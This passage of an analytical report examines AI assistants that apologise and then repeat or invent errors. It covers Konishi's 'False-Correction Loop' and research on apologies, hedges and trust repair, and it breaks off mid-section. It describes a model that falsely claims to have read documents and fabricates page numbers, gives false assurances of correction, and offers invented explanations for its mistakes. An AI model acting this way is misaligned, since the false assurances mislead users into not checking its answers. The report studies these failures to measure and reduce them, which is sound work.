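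### Konishi's False-Correction Loop

Hiroko Konishi, an independent researcher, named this sequence the "False-Correction Loop" and proposed a cause for it. The first version of Konishi's preprint, *Structural Inducements for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), documents one long dialogue with a commercial model that it calls "Model Z". The model claimed to have read scientific documents it had not read, and made up page numbers, sections and identifiers for them. It repeatedly apologised, claimed to have read the document, and made up new details.

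In *AI False Correction Loop*, the forum user DB2 gives a more detailed second-hand account of the exchange. Konishi asked about a preprint that existed only as an external PDF, and the model described an imaginary version of it. Konishi then corrected the model and supplied a link to the PDF or excerpts from it. The model thanked Konishi, said it had now read the real document, and gave another set of false details. According to DB2, this could go on for dozens of turns.

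While the model had only a link it could not open, it failed repeatedly because it lacked access to the text, as with the memory-bank essay. If it had been given excerpts and contradicted them, that would be a different failure, because the relevant text was then available. The forum account does not separate the two. When the model had only the link, an honest second reply would have been: "I have not read this PDF and can't open it. I made up the page numbers and identifiers. I can discuss any passage you paste here."

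The conversation about the memory-bank essay followed the same course as Konishi's loop, and *The Polite Liar* quotes an example of fabrication and apology from October 2024. The name is therefore more useful than Konishi's presentation of the loop as a new discovery. Konishi's claim that the behaviour is reproducible is harder to accept on this evidence, because the earlier inventions and apologies stay in the model's input, so ten failures in one dialogue are not ten independent trials. Measuring how often the loop begins would require many new conversations.

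Konishi attributes the loop to a reward hierarchy, in which training favours coherence and engagement over factual accuracy. This may be partly right, as OpenAI itself suggests that rewards for successful deception can teach a model to make false claims about its work. But Konishi studied only the model's output, which could have other causes. For example, a model could learn the sequence by imitating people who apologise and really have read the text, and its own earlier replies could then keep the pattern going.

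A developer could test the reward explanation by running the same dialogue many times on versions of one model from before and after reward training. If the loop were just as common in the earlier version, reward training could not be its main cause. Researchers outside the company could at least vary whether the link opens and delete the model's earlier replies in some runs.

Auditors could estimate how often the loop occurs without knowing its cause. The Tow Center and the BBC/EBU study rated replies to single questions, so neither measured what the assistants did after a complaint. Testers could answer every wrong reply with the same objection and count how often the assistant apologises and then invents something else. ChatGPT's 134 wrong answers in the Tow Center's test would have been enough to estimate this rate to within about nine percentage points. If testers pasted the missing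 article into half of the objections and added no new information to the other half, they could also measure how much less often the assistant repeats the failure when it has the text.

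## The argument that repetition after an apology is a failure of its own

An audit of this kind is worth running only if an apology followed by another fabricated answer is more than two wrong answers in a row. A sceptic could argue that the apology is only a courtesy between two errors. Whether that is right depends on what the user learns from the apology.

### What an apology conveys

The sociologist Erving Goffman classed apologies among "remedial interchanges". *Remembering Erving Goffman* says these allow people to re-establish relations after someone has broken a norm. *Removing Insult from Injury* (Harrison, 2017) lists the parts of Goffman's full apology: regret, a rejection of the wrongdoing and of the self that did it, a commitment to act rightly, penance and an offer of restitution.

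In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith describes an ideal he calls the "categorical apology". *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises its twelve features, which include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, feeling appropriate sorrow and committing to reform. Smith uses the list as a benchmark, so an apology can lack some of these features and still mean something. In *Just Apologies* (2013), he condenses the list into a few questions, including whether the offender promises not to repeat the offence and whether she keeps that promise.

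In *AI Apology*, a review of research on apologies by machines, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) also separate the promise from the follow-through. In their example, a café server distracted by a phone spills coffee over a customer's book, promises to keep the phone away, and then puts it away. They add that the information in an apology helps the recipient understand what went wrong, how far to trust the offender and what to expect next. This function is the most relevant to language models because it doesn't depend on whether the speaker feels anything.

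An apology normally conveys that the speaker recognises the error, accepts fault and intends to act differently. According to Bennett's *What Goes On When We Apologize?* (2022), people also believe that an apology changes the rights and responsibilities of both sides. For example, someone who has just accepted a colleague's apology may feel it is unfair to keep checking that colleague's work.

### The argument in steps

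Suppose a user gives an assistant a table of expenses, with £1,450 for January, £1,260 for February and £380 for March, and asks for the total. The assistant answers £2,710. The user points out that March is missing. The assistant replies, "You're right, I'm sorry, I left out March. Here is the corrected total", and gives £2,710 again. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first answer is a claim about the world, and it is wrong.
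2. The apology adds a claim about the assistant, that it has understood the error and will correct it.
3. The second answer repeats the error, so the added claim was false or unfounded.
4. The user had some reason to rely on that claim, and may have stopped checking because of it.
5. The user's normal remedy, telling the assistant about the error, has failed and is less likely to work next time.

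If these steps are right, the exchange contains a failure that two wrong totals alone would not.

The third step needs some care, because only the assurance was false. The assistant described its mistake accurately, since it had left out March. Even the false assurance may have had a good basis. If a model says it has fixed an error only when it is 95% likely to have done so, one assurance in twenty will still be false. A single repetition shows that the assurance was false, but only a pattern of repetitions shows that the model gives assurances without good grounds. An unfounded assurance can also turn out to be true by luck.

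Most of the harm comes from the fourth step. Suppose 100 users each receive a second answer, half of the answers are wrong, and anyone who checks a wrong answer finds the error. If 80 of the users check, 10 are left believing a wrong answer. If an assurance persuades half of those 80 not to check, the number rises to 30, even though the answers are as accurate as before. These checking rates are invented, and only experiments with people can show how much an apology changes them.

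The fifth step also depends on probabilities. Correction works well if the model made a slip, and badly if the model lacks something it needs, such as access to a page. Suppose correction works 80% of the time after a slip and 5% of the time otherwise, and the user thinks the two causes are equally likely. The first correction has a 42.5% chance of working. If it fails, the chance that the cause was a slip drops from 50% to 17%, and a second correction has only an 18% chance of working. At that point, most users would do better to look for another source than to correct the model again.

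### When an apology is uninformative

An apology is a useful signal only if the model apologises more often when it will correct the error than when it won't. Suppose users make 200 justified complaints, and the model will correct the error in 100 cases. It apologises in 95 of those cases and in 90 of the other 100. Of the 185 apologies, 95 come before a correction, which is about 51%. The user's estimate was already 50% before the apology, so the apology gives the user almost no information.

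| Apologises when it will correct the error | Apologises when it will not | Chance of correction after an apology | Chance of correction without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

When it can fix the problem, the model in the bottom row apologises just as readily as the model in the top row. It holds back when it can't, so readers can take its apology as a sign that a fix is likely. Longer or warmer apologies from the model in the top row would not give readers that information.

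The experiments on correction measured how often models acknowledge and revise, but not the two rates in the table. There is reason to suspect that these rates are often close, because a complaint alone can be enough to produce an apology. In AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything*, the blog's author opened new conversations by accusing ChatGPT of things it had not done. It apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive and for advising the author to plant radishes too late in the season. It also explained its reasoning for the radish advice and promised to tailor its advice better in future.

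In October 2024, Magnus and colleagues tried a less absurd complaint on Microsoft Copilot. They opened a conversation by saying that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot apologised and asked for the topic, so that it could "make sure I provide the correct information this time". It had little basis for that assurance, since it had not yet been given the question. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a model can produce a specific apology, and even an assurance, when the conversation contains no error.

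### Is the apology just politeness?

Harrison thinks that scholars have built too many requirements into the concept of an apology, and prefers a minimal definition, in which to apologise is to acknowledge that someone has been offended and to express regret for it. By this definition, an apology for the inconvenience on a broken machine's sign can be genuine, although it includes no promise about the future.

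The argument should not rest on the idea that every apology contains a promise. J. L. Austin, the philosopher who drew attention to utterances that perform an act instead of reporting one, gives that idea only limited support. In *How To Do Things with Words*, he first says that if "I apologize" succeeds, the speaker is committed to doing something afterwards. When he restates the point in the next lecture, he claims such a commitment only for "at least some kinds" of these utterances, and his example is contracts.

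The objection therefore holds for a bare "Sorry about that". If a model writes only those words and later makes the same error, the apology was just politeness and the error is the only failure. But "Here is the corrected total" is a claim about the number that follows it, and politeness does not make that claim true. This report therefore defines repetition after apology to cover only cases in which the model says or implies that it will correct the error.

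Users also have more reason to believe a chatbot than a recorded message. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) points out that nobody scripts a chatbot's apologies word for word. They can include details of the conversation, so they may look more like an explanation or an expression of empathy than a formula. Experienced users may still learn to ignore these apologies, which makes the assurance less harmful but also useless.

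### Can a model promise anything?

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't really apologise. They hold that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, and that even a chatbot with beliefs about the world would lack the first-person attitudes that an apology expresses. Such a chatbot also could not make plans or maintain a long-term relationship, so it could not honour a commitment.

Austin distinguishes two ways such an act can go wrong. Someone who promises without intending to deliver has still made a promise, though a hollow one. But someone who smashes a bottle against a ship and names it without the authority to do so has not named it. If Magnus and colleagues are right, a model's promise is more like the second case, so strictly speaking the model has made no promise that it could break.

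That may well be correct, but the argument requires only a claim that a user can reasonably rely on, not a promise. A satnav has no intentions, yet a driver who misses a train because the predicted arrival time was wrong can fairly complain about the prediction.

Magnus and colleagues come close to accepting this. They allow, for the sake of argument, that users can treat a chatbot's statements as if they were assertions, because the pretence helps users learn about the world. They reject this pretence for apologies, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry only adds to a fiction about the chatbot. Their argument is persuasive about remorse but much less so about "Here is the corrected total", which users can check against the table like any other statement. They also say that apologies could convey something useful if a chatbot apologised more for more serious mistakes and refused to apologise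 when it had made none.

The objection does hold against moral language. If a model has no intentions, it can't betray anyone, and "broken promise" is only a loose description. The objection also leaves open who should be responsible for the assurance. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that statements and promises always create commitments, so a chatbot's output creates commitments for which nobody is clearly responsible. Löhr thinks treating the chatbot as someone's proxy does not close this gap. A company could at least avoid widening it by not training its models to give assurances they can't support.

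### Is it one error counted twice?

The two totals of £2,710 are the same error and quite possibly have the same cause. If a developer fixes whatever makes the assistant drop the March row, the wrong totals and the false assurance will both disappear. Someone looking for bugs can reasonably file one report.

But the assistant could have made the same two errors without the false assurance, by replying, "I have added the table again and still get £2,710. I can't see what I am missing, so please check it in a spreadsheet." It would still have been wrong twice, but the user would have been warned and would have known how to check the total. The two exchanges differ only in what the assistant claimed about its second answer.

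The sceptic is partly right, though. A failed correction is evidence of a deeper problem whether or not the model apologised first, so the fifth step describes a harm of repetition in general. The apology itself adds a false assurance and discourages checking. A fair test would record false assurances separately from accuracy, since penalising the apology in the accuracy score would mix up the two.

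### People do this too

People also hold it against someone who apologises and then reoffends. Smith (2017), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies in Criminal Contexts*, writes that reoffending gives reason to reinterpret all of an offender's earlier apologies and "reduce their significance accordingly". An offender who promised to reform and failed will lack credibility next time, unless there is reason to think the future will differ from the past. If people already treat repetition after an apology as a separate failing in one another, that supports treating it as one in language models.

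A person can sincerely resolve to change and still repeat the error. The failure is therefore not unique to machines, and a single repetition does not make every earlier assurance dishonest.

The comparison also fails in ways that count against models. Apologising for serious harm can be painful, and Harrison worries that when it isn't, the option of apologising gives people less reason to avoid wrongdoing. A model loses nothing by apologising, so its willingness to apologise is no sign of effort. Reputation also works differently. If a colleague gives ten people the same false assurance, they will probably talk to each other and find out, but ten users of a chatbot usually don't know of one another.

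### Lie, indifference or mistaken prediction

The false assurance can be described in at least three ways. It would be a lie if the model represented that the correction would fail and said the opposite to deceive. It would be what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit" if the model produced it with no regard for whether it was true. Or it could be a mistaken prediction about the model's own success, much like a stated confidence of 95% in a false answer. Austin makes a similar distinction between saying what one does not think and being mistaken in what one thinks.

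The rates in the earlier table would help to choose between these descriptions. A model that gives assurances in 95% of cases where it will succeed and 90% of cases where it won't is close to indifferent, because whether it will succeed barely affects what it says. If the rates are 95% and 50%, its assurances look more like optimistic forecasts. The rates can't identify a lie, since a liar would also give the assurance in both cases. Identifying one would take evidence from inside the model, and the internal measurements so far concern answers and confidence, not promises to correct errors.

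A model's own admission is also poor evidence. *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?* (Davis, 2023) argues that ChatGPT turned mere bullshit into a lie when it admitted inventing a study and apologised. This doesn't follow, because the admission came only after Davis asked for the source and so can't show what the model had registered when it wrote the claim.

Magnus and colleagues doubt that Frankfurt's term, in its exact sense, applies to apologies, because an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate. They consider extending the term to cover indifference to what was done and why it was wrong. Assurances don't require this extension, because an assurance that the corrected total includes March can be accurate or inaccurate. Indifference to truth seems to best describe assurances that a model gives regardless of the circumstances, but nobody has yet measured how common those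 are.

The harm to the user is the same under all three descriptions. Someone who submits an expense claim for £2,710 is £380 short whether the model lied, didn't care or misjudged itself. The difference matters more to developers, who could improve a poor forecast with better calibration, while deliberate deception would be much more worrying.

### What an honest reply contains

Harland and colleagues argue that a system capable of apologising must be able to attribute the fault, explain its cause and adapt its behaviour. It may also need to detect the error, although a user can point it out. Many chatbots can do only some of this in a given conversation, so an honest reply has to make clear which. It should state what went wrong, if the model can tell, and either what the model will do differently or that it can't do better.

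| Situation | An honest reply to "You left out March" |
|---|---|
| The model can correct the error | "Yes, I left out March. £1,450 + £1,260 + £380 = £3,090." |
| It can't see the March figure | "The table I have ends at February, so I can't include March. Could you paste that row?" |
| It has already failed twice | "I have now left out March twice and may do so again. Please add the column in a spreadsheet." |
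| The user is mistaken | "March is already in the total. £1,450 + £1,260 + £380 = £3,090." |

The replies are informative because they vary with the situation. Where possible, they also include the working, so the user can check the correction in a few seconds instead of relying on an assurance.

A model should explain an error only if it can tell what caused it, because an invented explanation is another false claim. When Davis asked ChatGPT how it had made its mistake, ChatGPT cited its 2021 knowledge cutoff. Old training data might explain why a model misses a recent study, but not why it makes one up. It would have been better for ChatGPT to say that it didn't know why it had made the mistake.

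Magnus and colleagues quote a more candid reply from a Llama model. When a user asked why it would not provide links to its sources, the model first suggested copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse the sources. When the user objected, it wrote that its training data contained no web addresses, which is doubtful, and that it had been instructed not to give direct links. It then wrote that it had no insight into the reasons for this policy, and rightly withdrew both of its earlier explanations, which were unsupported.

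The word "sorry" is optional in all of these replies. Smith advises people who assess offenders' remorse not to expect emotional amplifiers such as "so very very deeply sorry" to convey the central meaning of an apology. The same advice applies to chatbot users.

Smith's point about repeat offenders also suggests that once a model has apologised and failed again, another assurance is worth little unless something has changed since the last one. If the user has pasted in the missing text or switched on a tool, the model can cite that as a reason to expect a better answer. Otherwise, it should not offer a third attempt as a correction.

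## Experiments with people: how hedges, apologies and repeated errors affect trust

Only experiments with people can show how often a false assurance stops someone from checking the next answer, and few such experiments have covered apologies from chatbots. The evidence is better for hedges, which can also change whether people check.

Researchers in this field distinguish trust, an attitude such as believing that an assistant is competent, from reliance, a behaviour such as copying its answer into a form. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, points out that transcripts show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or decide.

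Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Someone can distrust an assistant and still use its answer because checking would take too long, so lower trust is not always an improvement. A hedge helps if it makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject too many right ones.

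### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies and attributed to a fictional search assistant. Four of the assistant's eight answers were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

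One of the three groups saw answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

| Group | Gave the assistant's answer | Right overall | Right when the assistant was right | Right when it was wrong |
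|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points, nearly all of it on questions the assistant got wrong. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people answered about half of the questions the assistant got wrong incorrectly, compared with about a third for people who had no assistant. People without the assistant did best overall, which isn't surprising because the assistant was no more accurate than a coin toss. They used a web search for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw answers without hedges.

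People followed the assistant's answers less often when it used first-person hedges, but they rated it almost as trustworthy (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for plain answers). Their desire to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91. This drop gives some support to Xing's worry that users will abandon a model that often admits doubt, even though the people who saw the hedges got more questions right.

The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, since they were random and couldn't have helped people identify which answers were wrong. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal hedges had no such effect (32.8%). Kim and colleagues describe their breakdown by right and wrong answers as exploratory, and its margins of error are wide.

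The study also shows why researchers should not rely on people's own reports of checking sources. Participants said they used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One explained that it seemed good enough if a link's title agreed with the answer.

### When a hedge does more harm than good

A hedge on a right answer can lead people to reject it. In the impersonal group, accuracy on questions the assistant got right was 94.8% when the answer had no hedge and 83.1% when it had one. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0% with a hedge. So a hedge cost 11.7 points on right answers and gained 15.2 on wrong ones. If r is the chance that an answer is right, the hedge improves accuracy only when:

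15.2 × (1 − r) > 11.7 × r

That holds when r is below about 57%. First-person hedges lost only 3 to 4 points when the answer was right and gained about 8 when it was wrong, so their threshold is around 70%.

These thresholds are rough, and the table shows no loss on right answers when whole groups are compared. But they show why a result from an assistant that is wrong half the time can't justify hedging every answer. If a model were right 95% of the time and people reacted to its hedges in the same way, hedging every answer would lower people's accuracy by about 10 points with impersonal hedges and about 3 points with first-person ones.

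Constant hedging also wastes the time people spend checking answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedges 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. A user who checks all 150 hedged answers will find 60 errors. If the model hedges all 1,000 answers and the user still has time to check only 150, they will find only about 15 errors.

People may also stop noticing a warning that never changes, though none of these experiments ran long enough to test that. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that the major chat products already warn users to double-check answers, and that people often accept wrong answers anyway.

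### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

An alternative is to show which parts of an answer are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, again with four right and four wrong AI answers. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw each word shaded according to the probability the model had given it.

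Of the three displays, only the shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and the diagram also led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

A display meant as a warning can therefore reassure people. This may be because shading a few words dark red makes the unshaded ones look approved. People who study a diagram of supporting and opposing claims may also feel that they have already checked the answer. The experiment can't confirm either explanation, because the displays differed in appearance, level of detail and how the researchers calculated the scores.

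The study appeared in 2026 but used answers from GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. The model's age probably matters less here than in tests of the models themselves, because the researchers fixed the answers in advance and studied how people reacted. But today's models are right more often, and people used to that may react differently to a warning.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

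Random hedges can only make people more careful, while hedges that follow the model's own uncertainty could also help them see where to be careful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about the model's uncertainty readers currently receive. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

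Steyvers and colleagues asked each of 301 participants to read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers then compared each estimate with the model's internal confidence in that answer, which they calculated from its token probabilities.

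Readers who saw ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kind of measure. The internal confidence scores therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

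In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of honest wording by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

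The better estimates did not improve participants' answers. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answer, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Hedges did raise accuracy in the medical experiment, where people could search the web, so hedges seem to help mainly when people have another source.

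### How readers interpret the same words

How much people rely on an answer depends on how confidently it is worded. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Even similar phrases had very different rates, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's".

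The effect of "I'm not sure" was much larger here than in the medical experiment, where people still gave the same answer as the assistant 73% of the time after a first-person hedge. The medical answers also included an explanation with links, which may have outweighed the hedge. If so, a hedge at the top of a long, fluent reply protects readers less than the same hedge on its own.

Differences between languages add to the problem. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, used GPT-5 mini to write answers with varying levels of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They asked ten people per language to read 80 answers and rate how confident the AI sounded in each one, as a range of probabilities.

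On average, English readers placed the answers between 39% and 61%, Japanese readers between 34% and 60%, and Italian readers between 47% and 69%. Italian and Hindi readers read more confidence into the weakest expressions than most other groups did, while Japanese readers read less into the strongest. Individual readers' ranges were wide, averaging 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi, so a system that treats "probably" as exactly 70% assumes more precision than readers do.

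Some of these differences may come from the answers rather than the readers, because GPT-5 mini wrote separate expressions for each language and native speakers did not check all of them beforehand. The study may also understate disagreement, because Terranova and colleagues excluded readers whose lower limit for a confident expression was below 40% or whose upper limit for a doubtful one was above 60%, including three of the ten Hindi readers. Some of those excluded may have been careless, but others may have understood the words differently.

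Terranova and colleagues also used these readings to test 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Hedges were better calibrated than stated percentages but worse than token probabilities. Across all the methods, calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. A developer who tests hedges only in English will probably overestimate how well they work in other languages.

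### Mistakes and dishonesty between people

Once someone has noticed an error, a hedge is too late, and the assistant has to give them a reason to trust its next answer. Research on trust repair between people distinguishes failures of competence, such as honest mistakes, from failures of integrity, such as lies. According to *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), the best way to repair trust after a failure of competence is to show that one can find and fix the problem.

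The distinction comes from Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues (2004), who asked people to judge a job applicant accused of an accounting violation in an earlier job. An apology restored more trust than a denial if the violation seemed to result from a lack of knowledge, but a denial worked better if it seemed deliberate. One explanation is that people expect competent workers to make occasional mistakes, but treat a single dishonest act, which an apology confirms, as strong evidence of bad character.

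Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) used a repeated game to study promises. Participants could pass money to a partner, who could return some of it or keep it all. Trust recovered after a selfish partner began to behave well, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the partner had also deceived the participants, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of good behaviour.

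These results suggest how people might react when a model repeats an error after apologising. In the expenses table example, the user may take the first wrong total as a slip. When the assistant writes "Here is the corrected total" and gives the same figure, the user may start to doubt its honesty too.

But the user might just conclude that the assistant is even less competent than it seemed, since it can't tell whether it has corrected a sum. People who see a chatbot as a tool may not think about honesty at all. Experiments therefore need to test directly whether a repeated error changes how people explain the failure or only lowers their opinion of the assistant's ability.

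### Robots that fail more than once

The closest evidence comes from experiments with robots. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) studied people who worked with a robot that made three mistakes. According to the University of Michigan, 240 people took part. Esterwood's simulator, described in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023), puts a person and a robot in a virtual warehouse to process ten boxes. The robot fetches each box, and the person checks its serial number against a display. When the robot makes a mistake, it brings the wrong box, which wastes the team's time and can lose it points.

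The robot responded to its mistakes with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored people's view of its ability or its integrity. Denials were the least effective, and the other three worked about equally well.

Promises did no worse than apologies and explanations, which is some evidence that people don't punish broken promises especially severely. But Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so they could not see whether integrity ratings dropped when the robot first broke a promise. In a separate experiment that measured trust after every mistake, the robot's response made a significant difference only after the second mistake.

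By contrast, a study by Nesset and colleagues found that a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure at all, according to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026). This is the most direct support for the idea that a broken assurance does extra damage, but it does not show whether people thought the robot was dishonest or just incapable.

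Tabatabaei and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which 54 people each solved six shape puzzles with a real robot. The robot failed in three of the puzzles. It froze while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick one up. Eighteen people saw the same kind of failure all three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. Repeating the same failure was no more damaging than varying it. Tabatabaei and colleagues report in their summary that it was less damaging, but the difference in trust was not statistically significant. People rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a different kind than after a repeat, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. People may forgive a familiar failure more easily because they know what to look out for.

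The robot's apologies described what had gone wrong but didn't promise to avoid it next time, so the robot repeated its error without breaking a promise. If repeating an error does no extra damage to trust but breaking a promise does, the extra damage comes from the false assurance. That would fit the conceptual case for treating repetition after an apology as a separate failure. But the repeated condition had only 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

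### Chatbots that correct themselves

Sen and Lee tested how a chatbot recovers from a single error. They had 120 people chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, a web page, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself corrected the claim.

Corrections from Drew, Dr. Kerry and the web page reduced belief in the false claim about equally. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of its expertise showed a similar pattern. Several people took the correction as a sign of honesty, and one said, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew."

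Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. They compared the groups' ratings at the end of the session, so the results do not show whether, or how far, trust fell after the error. Still, the difference between the groups suggests that people read a single corrected error as an honest mistake, which is the first half of the proposed shift from competence to integrity.

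Drew's correction was accurate, so it deserved some credit. But participants would have seen the same evidence of honesty in a fluent correction that contained a new error they didn't notice. The exchanges in *Who's Sorry Now* also ended well. Its 162 participants compared pairs of chatbot replies, each with an error, an apology and a resolution, so their preferences can't show how people react when the resolution fails.

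When the robot in the experiment misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, it earned significantly more trust by saying "Something might have gone wrong with me" and apologising than by saying nothing. Naming the fault and correcting it did not earn significantly more trust than the vague apology. The vague apology was honest, because it told people they might have to fix the problem themselves. But if people reward an admission almost as much as a repair, developers who train on user ratings may get models that are better at apologising than at correcting errors.

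Losing too much trust is also harmful. The University of Michigan quotes Esterwood's concern that a robot may never get the chance to show that it has improved, and Robert's that workers may try to bypass it. Sen and Lee cite research in which people trusted a robot more than they had at the start after it demonstrated an improvement. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to show its working with a corrected total.

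### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments measured how people judge a language model's competence and honesty after it promises a correction and fails again. The robot studies are an imperfect substitute because people can usually see the robot fail. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a report they haven't read may never find out that the second summary is also wrong, so any trust gained from the apology would remain.

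Most of the studies were also short, and their participants had little at stake. The median participant in the medical experiment took about 20 minutes, and Kim and colleagues discarded 252 of 656 responses under their quality rules. They warn that people may behave differently when they ask about their own symptoms or have used a system many times. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which trust in a robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. People may also learn which errors to expect from a chatbot if they notice enough of them.

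Researchers could test this directly by giving every participant a wrong total from a chatbot and having them point out the missing figure. Half would then get a new total introduced as "the corrected total", and half would get one with no assurance. Within each half, the new total would be right for some people and wrong for others. The researchers would record who checked it, then reveal the correct total and ask participants to rate the chatbot's competence and honesty separately.

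If the assurance discourages checking, fewer people will check when they receive it, whether or not the total is right. If a broken assurance changes how people explain the error, they will give lower honesty ratings when a wrong total came with an assurance than when it came without one, even if competence ratings are the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in checking from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 290 people with the assurance and 290 without, compared with the 40 in each of Sen and Lee's groups.

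## Training and instruction experiments: what makes models more candid

Developers can make false assurances rarer by training their models differently or giving them better instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of the behaviour they aim for.

### What developers ask for

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It organises its guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Under a new section on human oversight, the model should also make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI had already added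 a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI's rule was that a model that can't follow an instruction should say so explicitly and then carry out the remaining instructions, or refuse if there was no way to proceed. An assistant that can't open a newspaper link should therefore admit it before offering other help.

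Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the old edition listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks, while the new one combines them as failures originating with the model. He would have kept them separate. The distinction is useful here because adding up a column wrongly and falsely claiming to have checked the total may need different remedies. OpenAI also now lets users override the rule on controlling and communicating side effects.

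In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The constitution's list of professional standards includes honesty about what Claude did and didn't do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made. Anthropic also asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety.

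None of these passages specifically addresses a model that apologises and then repeats its error. The closest is another of Anthropic's professional standards, "doing what you say you'll do". OpenAI's honesty value implicitly covers the case, since a model that writes "Here is the corrected total" above the old figure is not being truthful about what it has done. But both are only goals, as KIberblick points out about OpenAI's.

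### A reward for honest confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do.

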